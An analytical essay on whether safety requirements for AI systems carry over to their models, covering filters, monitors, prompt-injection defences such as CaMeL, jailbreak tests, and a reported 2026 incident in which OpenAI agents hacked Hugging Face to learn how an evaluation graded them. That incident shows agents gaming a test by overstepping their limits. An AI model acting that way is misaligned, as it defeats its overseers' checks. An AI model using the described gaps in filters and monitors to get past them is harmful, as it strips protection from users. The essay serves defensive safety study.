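Suppose the model gives a forbidden reply to one hostile message in ten, and the filter misses one in ten of those replies. Then one hostile message in a hundred gets a forbidden reply past the filter. Halving the model's failure rate would halve that number, and the model's training would still offer some protection if someone switched the filter off.

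The calculation assumes that the filter works as well on the model's failures as elsewhere. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) applies an older engineering concern, common mode failure, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If a builder makes the filter by fine-tuning a copy of the chatbot's model, a message that fools one may well fool the other. The second factor could then be close to 1, and the filter would add almost no protection.

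McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, also note that their field may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attacks on language models often succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on the use. How good the model has to be also depends on the system's other layers, so this argument supports requiring something of the model but doesn't establish how much.

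### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor think that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions by looking at the model alone. Their main concern is misuse, and their main example is phishing, in which a deceptive email lures someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person.

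The text of a phishing email is usually innocuous. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show to the model. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would therefore be to stop it from writing emails, including honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in email scanners and blocklists of web addresses.

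They make the same argument about biological weapons, where most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work. It also applies to disinformation, because an accurate summary of news stories can mislead people once somebody else adds misleading context.

Giving a model enough context to judge a user's intentions well would require extensive access to that user's personal information, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay argues that this would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and would create new ways to steal data. Wybitul (2025) observes that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who requested it and why, and proposes verifying users outside the model.

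Narayanan and Kapoor limit the scope of their argument. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on them for legal or medical advice and get wrong answers. Within misuse, they make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They originally made another for sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader objected. A request for such an image does not show whether the person consented, so a model can avoid the harm only by refusing all intimate images. They still consider this trade-off worthwhile, because people lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails.

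They put this correction in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for the main argument. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile, missing context does not by itself rule out a requirement on the model. It makes the requirement a matter of cost. Suppose that a fraction *p* of some type of request comes from people who will each do harm *h*, and that everyone else would gain *b* from an answer. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart should refuse them all if

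*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If one email request in a thousand serves a fraud, refusing them all is worthwhile only if the average fraudulent email does about a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. For intimate images, the benefit of an ordinary request, *b*, is much smaller.

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He grants that they made important points but rejects the sweeping version of their claim. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment. Choosing well takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude either level do not help.

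The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions and said that aligning models (training them to behave as intended) was not useless. They are also partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can call a model safe without naming a context, while O'Keefe asks where an intervention does the most good. The biology example shows that both can be right. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data without judging any user's intentions, so the argument from missing context does not apply to this measure. But removing the material does not make the model safe for every purpose, and it may make the model less helpful to honest biologists.

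### The dispute since 2025

A different kind of harm occurred in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Missing context explains this poorly, because no malicious user had disguised the purpose of the task.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call alignment helpful but insufficient for preventing such incidents. They argue that additional investment would do more good in "control", measures outside the model that restrict an agent, and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking.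 They still hold that neither alignment nor control works against malicious users, who need to be stopped by defences further downstream.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay, argues that technical progress on alignment is urgent. The journalist Derek Thompson responded to the same essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and seemed to support government limits on which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such limits depend on a single chokepoint. Because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months, they would rather put the effort into strengthening hospitals, power grids and the screening of synthetic biology orders. Their argument also counts against relying too heavily on the model's wide reach, since a defence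 concentrated in one place fails everywhere at once.

### Parts and their surroundings

Engineers in other industries have long had to decide how much they can establish about a part before they know where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of a product in its setting "downstream" safety, and developers' assessment of general models "upstream" safety. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the main safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they approach.

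A car-industry standard allows engineers to analyse a part without a specific use in mind. One member of the York team advised on one such part, an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to the rear axle, each rear wheel or all four wheels. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Mock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from self-driving cars. Carmakers describe the conditions in which a vehicle should work, such as roads and weather, and test it under those conditions. Mock and colleagues think it practically impossible to write such a description for a foundation model, which is why developers fall back on benchmarks. They apply both the requirements and the tests to the application, just as a programming team that starts using AI-generated code has no reason to stop testing the finished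 software. Some properties exist only once there is an application, such as whether the people working with it keep enough freedom to act.

Both groups see some use in testing models. McDermid and colleagues want upstream tests to identify general ways a model can go wrong, so that downstream engineers can look for them in a particular product. For example, if a model does badly on inputs that differ from its training data, the builder of a self-driving car should ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre. In their proposed safety case, the argument about the general model is a separate module that supports the argument about the system but does not replace it.

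### Which rules the arguments support

A ban on content that is wrong in every product can apply to the model almost unchanged. Other faults, such as stereotypes, insults and invented facts, are merely undesirable in most products. A minimum standard for the model is justified for these faults because the model generates the text and is widely used. The builder of each product then has to decide whether that standard is high enough.

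Downstream builders have limited knowledge of the model, which is a reason to require its provider to disclose information and give notice. The value of a second line of defence is a reason to apply rules on security and resistance to attack to the model too, though how strong its defences must be depends on the other layers. If the harm comes from what a user intends to do with an ordinary output, a requirement on the model makes sense only where little would be lost by refusing everyone.

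Testers' lack of access does not support any rule. The arguments give almost no support for holding a model to the rules on how accurate a product must be at its particular job, who can overrule it, or what customers must learn before using it.

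## Does a requirement on the whole imply one on the part?

The usual justification for deriving model requirements from system guidelines is invalid, and its conclusion would be of little use even if it were true. The argument is that a model is part of a system, so the model's requirements are a subset of the system's. If this inference were valid, a guideline for systems would determine what a model must do, regardless of the benefits and drawbacks, whereas the practical arguments only give somebody a reason to improve the model.

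### Parts and kinds

A requirement on a whole does not generally apply to its parts. A bus must have an emergency exit, for example, but its engine need not have one. A language model is a component of an AI system, not a kind of AI system, at least under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose, so a rule for AI systems does not necessarily apply to the model. The inference from systems to models probably sounds right because rules for a category do apply to everything in it. For example, a rule for all AI systems applies to chatbots, which are a kind of AI system.

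If a model were a kind of system, every rule for systems would apply to models, and models might have further rules of their own. The system's requirements would then be a subset of the model's (*S* ⊆ *M*), which is the transfer claim. The subset claim reverses this relation. Someone who loosely thinks of a model as a small system could easily confuse the two claims.

Even if the subset claim is true, it doesn't identify which of the system's requirements apply to the model. A list of ten requirements has 1,024 subsets, including the empty one, so the claim would hold even for a model with no requirements. Choosing the subset requires a separate argument.

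*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examines what developers should document about a model. It starts from 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, 25 of them research papers, and leaves out matters relevant only to systems, such as accessibility. Its final list of 43 requirements also draws on documentation frameworks and published model cards.

Sorting requirements this way takes judgement. Several of the guidelines call for continuous checks on accuracy, including human oversight and criteria for retraining. Puhlfürß and colleagues counted an explanation of these checks as a requirement for model documentation. But of the three documentation frameworks they compared, only IBM's fact sheets cover such checks, and fact sheets describe whole systems. Model developers may neglect the subject, or they may be unable to describe the checks because other companies will carry them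 out in products that don't exist yet.

### Requirements that come from the design

The subset claim is also false. Suppose a guideline requires a person to review doubtful loan decisions. One bank's model attaches a confidence score to each recommendation, and the bank's software sends every case with a score below 0.9 to an employee. If the model gives a score of 0.95 to cases it gets wrong half the time, those cases never reach the employee. The model therefore needs reliable confidence scores, although the guideline doesn't mention scores. If another bank had an employee review every application, its model would not need to produce a score.

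Engineers call this a derived requirement. Louisiana State University's *Requirements Module* (2022), teaching material on space systems engineering, gives the example of a car that must accelerate from 0 to 100 km/h in a certain time. The engineers use this target to set a maximum mass and a minimum horsepower, neither of which the customer asked for. The module adds that splitting a system into parts creates interfaces between them, which need requirements too. In the first bank, for example, the score has to arrive with the recommendation, in a form the software can read.

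Derived requirements are normal in engineering. *Stakeholder Requirements Definition* (Faisandier, Roedler and colleagues) explains that they result from the design team's decisions. They must not conflict with what the stakeholders asked for, but they might not trace back to any of it. NASA's *Requirements Management* tells engineers to trace each requirement to a parent, or to identify it as "self-derived" and get agreement from the people responsible for the level above. If they can do neither, they should suspect that their records are wrong or that the requirement is unnecessary.

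Faisandier and colleagues advise engineers to add derived requirements to the official list of system requirements, so a defender of the subset claim could argue that a derived requirement joins the list once engineers adopt the design. This makes the claim true, but only by changing the meaning of "the system's requirements" to include those of one bank's design. The guideline applies to every bank, and nobody could learn from it that the model needs reliable scores.

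A part may even have to do something the whole must not do. For example, a classifier in the shop's filter has to label some messages as abusive, but the chatbot should not call its customers abusive.

### One requirement, many specifications

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, distinguished three types of statement to explain how a requirement relates to the thing that engineers build to meet it. A *requirement* describes how the customer wants the world to be. *Domain knowledge* describes how the world is, regardless of what the engineers build. A *specification* describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world.

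*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The computer that controls the turnstile can't carry out this requirement as stated, because it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier but not entries, and it can't make a visitor insert a coin. It can only lock and unlock the barrier.

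Because each visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked, the computer can meet the requirement by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. This rule is a specification because it refers only to events the computer can detect and restricts only what the computer controls.

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the general relationship as

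{*Spec*, *Asm*, *Dom*} ⊨ *Req*.

The requirement (*Req*) holds if the machine meets its specification (*Spec*) and both the assumptions about its surroundings (*Asm*) and the relevant facts about the world (*Dom*) are true. The symbol ⊨ means that the statements on its left together guarantee the one on its right.

The guarantee does not work in reverse. The zoo could instead employ a ticket clerk, and the requirement that nobody enter without paying would then require nothing of a computer. Van Lamsweerde makes the same point about a car's automatic handbrake. The driver could release it with a button or a spoken command, or the software could infer that the driver wants to start. Each option needs a different specification. The transfer claim holds only if the requirement alone implies a particular specification, and it usually doesn't.

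In this account, the "machine" is everything the engineers are building. To apply the account to an AI model, one has to treat the model as the machine, and the interface, filters and reviewers as its surroundings. Van Lamsweerde allows this, since engineers can narrow the machine's boundary as they divide responsibilities among components.

The rule that the shop's customers must know they are dealing with a machine is about what customers know, which fits Zave's claim that where requirements are concerned, the environment "is the only thing". A notice above the chat window meets the rule only if customers read the notice. The software firm could instead rely on the model to say so in its first reply, assuming that the interface always displays that reply in full. Only then would the model have a disclosure requirement.

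The assumptions also matter for the sufficiency claim, because if one is false, a component can meet its specification while the system breaks the rule. In van Lamsweerde's example, the software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't want to move, even though the software meets its specification. A similar mistake may have contributed to a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw. The braking logic apparently relied on the wheels turning whenever the aircraft was moving along the runway, which isn't true when it slides on a film of water.

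Tests of AI models rely on assumptions like these too. A tester who applies results from a model without web search to a product with web search assumes that the difference doesn't matter, but *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* found that it does. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sensibly recommends that developers give reviewers a description of the system that the safety case assumes, including any unstated assumptions.

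### Safety as an emergent property

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, objects to the transfer and sufficiency claims on more general grounds. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). In *Safety-III*, she calls safety *emergent*, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be found by examining them one at a time.

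One of her examples is a gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger. Firing it away from oneself in an empty desert is safe, but firing it in a crowded mall is not, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. In a real case from the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused fatal overdoses in several patients. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, used some of the same software but had hardware interlocks that prevented overdoses.

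Leveson thinks studying parts separately works only if taking the system apart does not distort the property of interest and the interactions between the parts are simple and fully known. She argues that complex systems of people and technology seldom meet these conditions. For example, a hospital laboratory may analyse a sample correctly, but the patient may still come to harm because the result doesn't reach the doctor properly.

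Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from missing context mainly concerns malicious users, but Leveson's applies even if every user is honest and every component works. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) describes a mobile robot that could kill someone without any part failing, because it cannot stop early enough for moving obstacles.

Engineers can still set requirements for a component. Leveson wants them to control both the behaviour of individual components and the interactions between them. Gleirscher and Kugele add that once engineers have divided a system into components, they can restate the system's safety as a combination of component properties. However, their survey, which focused on two decades of applied research, found a lack of work on how to do this. Emergence is therefore a good objection to deriving a model requirement from a guideline alone, but a much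 weaker objection to deriving one from a guideline and a system design together.

The transfer claim also fails for some properties that aren't emergent, such as mass. A spacecraft's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. In LSU's example, designers divide a spacecraft's 1,000 kg limit among three subsystems, allocating them 200, 500 and 300 kg. If they instead applied the 1,000 kg limit to each subsystem, the craft could weigh 3,000 kg.

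### One harmful answer in 10,000

Many requirements on AI systems limit how often mistakes can happen, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never make one. Van Lamsweerde noted that such requirements make specifications much harder to derive.

Suppose a guideline allows a chatbot at most one harmful answer in 10,000, a rate of *L* = 0.0001. The model produces harmful text at rate *m*, and a filter catches a share *d* of it. Other components make further answers harmful at rate *e*, for instance by displaying an outdated safety notice that the filter doesn't check. If no answer is harmful for both reasons, the system's rate is

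*m*(1 − *d*) + *e*.

This has to be at most *L*, so the model's rate has to satisfy

*m* ≤ (*L* − *e*) / (1 − *d*).

| Share the filter catches (*d*) | Harm from other components (*e*) | Highest acceptable model rate (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 or less | No limit |
| Any | More than 0.0001 | No model is good enough |

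The guideline is the same in every row, but the model's limit ranges from 0.0001 to no limit at all. The model's limit equals the system's only in the first row, where there is no filter and no other source of harm. A perfect filter could be one that blocks all answers, which would satisfy the guideline but make the chatbot useless.

The formula also shows when each claim about the model holds. If a model is exactly at the system's limit, the filter removes harm at a rate of *d* × *L*. If the other components add less than this, any model that meets the system's limit is good enough, so the sufficiency claim holds, but the transfer claim fails because a somewhat worse model would also be good enough. If they add more than *d* × *L*, the transfer claim holds and the sufficiency claim fails. For example, with *d* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.00008, the model may err at a rate of only 0.00004. A model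 that just met the system's limit would produce a system rate of 0.00013, which is too high.

So when *e* and *d* × *L* differ, exactly one of the two claims is true, and nobody can tell which without knowing about the rest of the system.

All of this treats *d* as a fixed number, but *d* should be the share of *this model's* errors that the filter catches. A filter that catches 95% of harmful text in a general test may catch far less of a particular model's errors, especially if the filter and the model were trained on similar data. If the filter misses all of the model's errors, *d* is 0 and the model's limit returns to 0.0001.

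Even a partial overlap makes a large difference. Suppose the filter can't detect one in ten of the model's harmful answers and catches 95% of the rest. Then *d* is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the limit on the model's rate falls from 0.002 to about 0.0007. At a model rate of 0.002, the system's rate would be 0.00029, nearly three times what the guideline allows.

Improving the model may then help less than one would expect from its test scores. If the developer halves the model's error rate from 0.002 to 0.001 but removes only errors the filter could detect, the undetectable errors remain at 0.0002, and the detectable errors that the filter misses add 0.00004. The system's error rate falls only from 0.00029 to 0.00024, or by about a sixth.

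The model's own rate also varies with the messages the model receives. The same weights will produce harmful text more often on an open website that attracts hostile users than in a tool for booking dentist appointments. Testers can therefore check a requirement such as "*m* must be below 0.002" without the rest of the system only if the requirement specifies which inputs to use.

### When a requirement does transfer

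A requirement on an AI system implies the same requirement on its model when any violation by the model makes the whole system violate the requirement. A compliant system must then contain a compliant model. Three situations seem to meet this condition.

**Nothing else can prevent or repair the violation.** In some products the model's text goes directly to the user, with no filter or reviewer. In others the check comes too late. An employee who reads an agent's log the next morning can't undo an email the agent has already sent. The requirement applies to the model only if the model can also break the rule by itself, whatever the user's purpose. A model can break a ban on sexual images of children this way, but not a ban on phishing, which depends on the user's purpose.

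Some requirements on a whole apply by their nature to each part. Faisandier and colleagues mention paint colour, which engineers can assign directly to each visible part of a product. A rule that no component may send customer data abroad works the same way and would cover the model along with every other component. Requirements about totals or averages don't apply to each part in this way, and a system can fail some requirements, including certain definitions of fairness, even when every model in it meets them.

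When one part does the whole job, a requirement on the whole can pass directly to that part. LSU calls this "flow-down" and gives the example of a spacecraft's communications requirements, which engineers may pass unchanged to the communications subsystem. If a guideline requires a translation service to translate accurately, and the service consists of a model and a text box, almost the same requirement applies to the model. The relationship is no longer that simple once the builder adds a human editor.

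A lawmaker can also apply a rule to the model directly, so that nobody has to infer the requirement from a rule on the system. NASA makes a similar exception for requirements imposed from outside a project. Otherwise, it regards a requirement that engineers merely repeat at a lower level as a sign that the requirement may not belong at the higher one.

These conditions are harder to apply to general-purpose models, since a model may meet them in one product and not in another. Its provider usually doesn't know which filters each downstream provider will use. A cautious provider could therefore assume there is no filter and hold the model to the system's limit of one harmful answer in 10,000. This may be good policy, but it is stricter than the guideline requires for products with an effective filter. It also doesn't guarantee that every product will comply, because *e* depends on components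 that the downstream providers choose.

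## Can a system comply when its model would not?

The transfer claim is false if even one system meets a rule that its model, tested alone, breaks. Claude Fable 5 is a good candidate because Anthropic offers the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, as Mythos 5. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities the strongest of any model in the world. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with the safeguards set to block requests outright. The testers did not try to get around the safeguards, so the result covers only straightforward requests. For those, Fable 5 seems to meet a rule against helping people hack, although its model has the skill and would use it without the safeguards.

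### Filters on inputs and outputs

An input filter checks what goes into a model, and an output filter checks what comes out. Most of these filters are trained models themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, adds that they have to be fast because they run while the user waits.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compares one model with and without filters. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content (a recipe for mustard is fine, but one for mustard gas is not), used Claude to generate many examples of both, and trained the filters on them. It then tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing needed by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish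 from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The newer version in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses much less computing. A small probe checks every exchange using the model's activations, which the model computes anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger filter, which checks both sides of the conversation. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates the extra computing at about 1%. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), none of them got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

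OpenAI also uses filters that read activations, and trains them separately for each model because activation patterns differ. A builder who changes the model therefore has to train a new filter, but the filter doesn't require the model to refuse anything.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports separate scores for the model and the monitors around it. On the most severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (95.8%). It wrongly refused far fewer harmless biology questions (1.1%, down from 8.3%). In a separate test, the monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. If the model and the monitors failed independently, about three severe biology prompts in 1,000 would get an unsafe answer. OpenAI trains the two separately to make their failures less alike,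 but this estimate is rough because the biology figures come from different test sets. OpenAI does not say that the monitors allowed it to relax the model, but a company with good monitors can let its model refuse less.

The main drawback of filters is that they wrongly block some requests. When a filter on Fable 5 flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the filters blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but reports that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity filter added in June flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The filters on Fable 5.1 are more precise than Fable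 5's were at launch, but they still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. It can also take a lot of computing to monitor agents. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, notes that when customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks all of its tool use for misaligned behaviour, at significant cost.

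When a system passes requests to another model, it is harder to say which model has to comply. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers them. Whether the system gives dangerous help with hacking therefore depends on the filter and Opus 4.8, and hardly at all on the Fable 5 model itself.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face may be another example. OpenAI believes, from retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented it. If so, whether the model breaks the rule depends on its configuration. But OpenAI is judging its own safeguards, and nobody can rerun the incident.

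### Designs that keep outside text from triggering actions

Filters make violations rarer but cannot rule them out. Builders can sometimes do better against prompt injection, which is most dangerous for agents, since an agent that reads a stranger's email may follow instructions in it.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. They propose narrower agents, built on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Their six designs follow this principle to different degrees. They think a carefully designed system may stay secure "even if the underlying language model itself is vulnerable".

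| Design | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the user's own message is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no powers reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that one document |
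| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | The text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which software then runs | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its final reply | The lookup that the message asked for |

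Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is an example of "code, then execute". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the text, and emails the result to the boss's address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The second model, called the quarantined model, has no tools, and the planning model never sees the calendar or the formatted text.

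The interpreter also labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Before every action, it runs the system's policies, which are short, prewritten functions that allow or deny the action based on these labels. For example, a policy might stop the assistant from emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

An instruction planted in the calendar cannot add an action, because the planning model finished the program before any software opened the calendar. It can still corrupt the email's text and influence which of the program's existing branches runs. This guarantee comes from the interpreter and the separation of the two models, and it holds even if the planted text fully controls the quarantined model's output. It assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy and that the interpreter tracks the data correctly, though the current interpreter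 misses some indirect dependencies.

Measurements mostly support the claim that a system can comply when its model would not. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested teams of agents with 949 attacks on each of five models. GPT-4.1 did what the attacker wanted in 36.1% of trials without CaMeL and in 0.5% with it. The average over the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, even though the researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies and relied on its separation alone. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 still resisted every attack, so a builder can sometimes get the same result from the model, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

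The few attacks that got through all did so because each agent in a team trusts requests from the agent above it, even when they contain outside text. Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the system to pass outside text separately from instructions, and no attack succeeded after that.

These guarantees reduce the number of tasks a system completes. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planning model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data, so the program cannot add a step if a result shows that one is needed.

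*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as undefended agents, but in later reruns it performed much worse. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Part of the drop in performance may come from adapting CaMeL to the test. Its planning model needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to get reasonable results.

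*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked every attack with policy checking on, but again completed far fewer tasks. With checking off, 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded against one model. Presumably these attacks changed the data inside permitted actions, which separating the models does not prevent.

CaMeL also adds a requirement for the model, since the planner has to write a correct program for data it hasn't seen. A guideline on prompt injection is unlikely to mention this skill, so it is a derived requirement, like the confidence scores in the bank example.

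### Permissions, fixed responses and human review

A simpler safeguard is to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces such limits in software outside the model and tests them as if an attacker already controlled the model. The testers insert the attacker's command directly among the agent's actions, so whether it succeeds depends mainly on the limits. In interactive use with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limits lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points.

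In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, SecureClaw and Progent, two systems that restrict an agent's privileges, each completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. Some attacks on Progent succeeded, so its users got more work done but had weaker protection.

The shop's chatbot could also work from a fixed list of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar customer-service bot, which can only choose among actions such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order or pointing the customer to the password settings. If the software then displays stored text, customers see nothing the model wrote, so the chatbot cannot insult anyone or invent a refund policy, however badly its model would behave in an open conversation. But it also turns away reasonable requests that nobody thought to put on the list. A chatbot that can cancel orders can have a similar safeguard if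 customers must log in and the software blocks access to other customers' orders.

Human review can stop a violation before it happens. A user who asked an assistant to write an email will probably not mind reading it on a computer screen before it goes out, but reviewing it through a voice assistant is harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that runs commands on a user's computer. They expect review to work badly there, because the user would have to approve many commands that a non-expert wouldn't understand. Even an attentive reviewer can miss a violation that isn't visible in the text.

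### Which objections put a requirement back on the model?

**Filters miss cases.** The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and each time found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours. The institute knew more about the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific problems, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

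In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of the safeguards after the first, limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. OpenAI reports a much higher figure, 94.8%, for its monitors, but the two tests used different prompts and the safeguards may have changed before the general release, so neither number establishes how well they work now.

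This objection restores a requirement on the model, usually a looser one than the system's, as the error-rate formula shows. But sometimes the filter contributes nothing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two filters that can read only text, and they blocked none of 100 harmful inputs in a channel they could not read. If a product accepts images and its filter reads only text, the model alone has to meet the system's requirement for images, unless the builder adds a suitable filter or stops accepting images.

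A model's training can also make it refuse when outer filters are off. In one hazardous biology task, SecureBio found that the release candidate refused outright with OpenAI's filters disabled, while a variant without refusal training set a record score.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded human reviewers may approve unsafe actions, although they do not measure how often. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight calls the tendency to rely too much on a system's output "automation bias". A system whose reviewers approve nearly everything is almost as exposed as one with no reviewers.

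But a bank can compensate for weak human review without holding the model to a stricter standard. It could give each employee fewer cases, hide the model's recommendation until the employee has formed an opinion, or require a second signature for some of the software's actions. Weak review places a requirement on the model only if the design depends on the model to direct the reviewers' attention, as when confidence scores determine which loans they see. In other designs, the bank mainly needs to know what mistakes the model tends to make so that reviewers can look for them, which gives the provider a duty to inform the bank.

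The software firm behind the shop's chatbot might assume that the model is safe by itself and never add a filter. If the model's provider runs filters on its own servers, as OpenAI does for biology, the firm gets them automatically. Otherwise, the chatbot may have no safeguards outside the model. In that case, the system's requirement can apply to the model in full.

A firm can still comply by choosing a better model or adding a filter, but only if it knows how the model behaves without the filter. If the firm is willing to comply, the objection therefore supports only a duty for the model's developer to disclose that behavior. Separate scores for the model and its monitors, like those in the GPT-5.6 system card, are the right kind of information because a combined score would mislead anyone whose product lacks the same monitors. Some firms will ignore even a clear warning, which is a practical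 reason to set a minimum standard for models, but that standard would be a new rule, not a consequence of the guideline for systems.

**Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.** A company can keep a filter in place while its model runs only on its own servers, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. A guideline for systems may still bind people who download the weights, but someone who wants help with a weapon will not obey it. Closed models are not entirely safe either. Anthropic worries that competitors could use Fable 5's answers to train near-frontier models and release those without appropriate safeguards, and OpenAI counts protecting its weights from theft among its safety measures.

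For harms that the user intends, this objection restores a requirement on the model, because the weights are the only component that reaches every user. But the requirement differs from the system's. A chatbot can satisfy a ban on helping with biological weapons by refusing, while someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. A better requirement for open weights is that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and does not easily learn it. Developers pursue this by removing hazardous material from the training data. A developer could also withhold the weights, which would make the requirement a condition on release.

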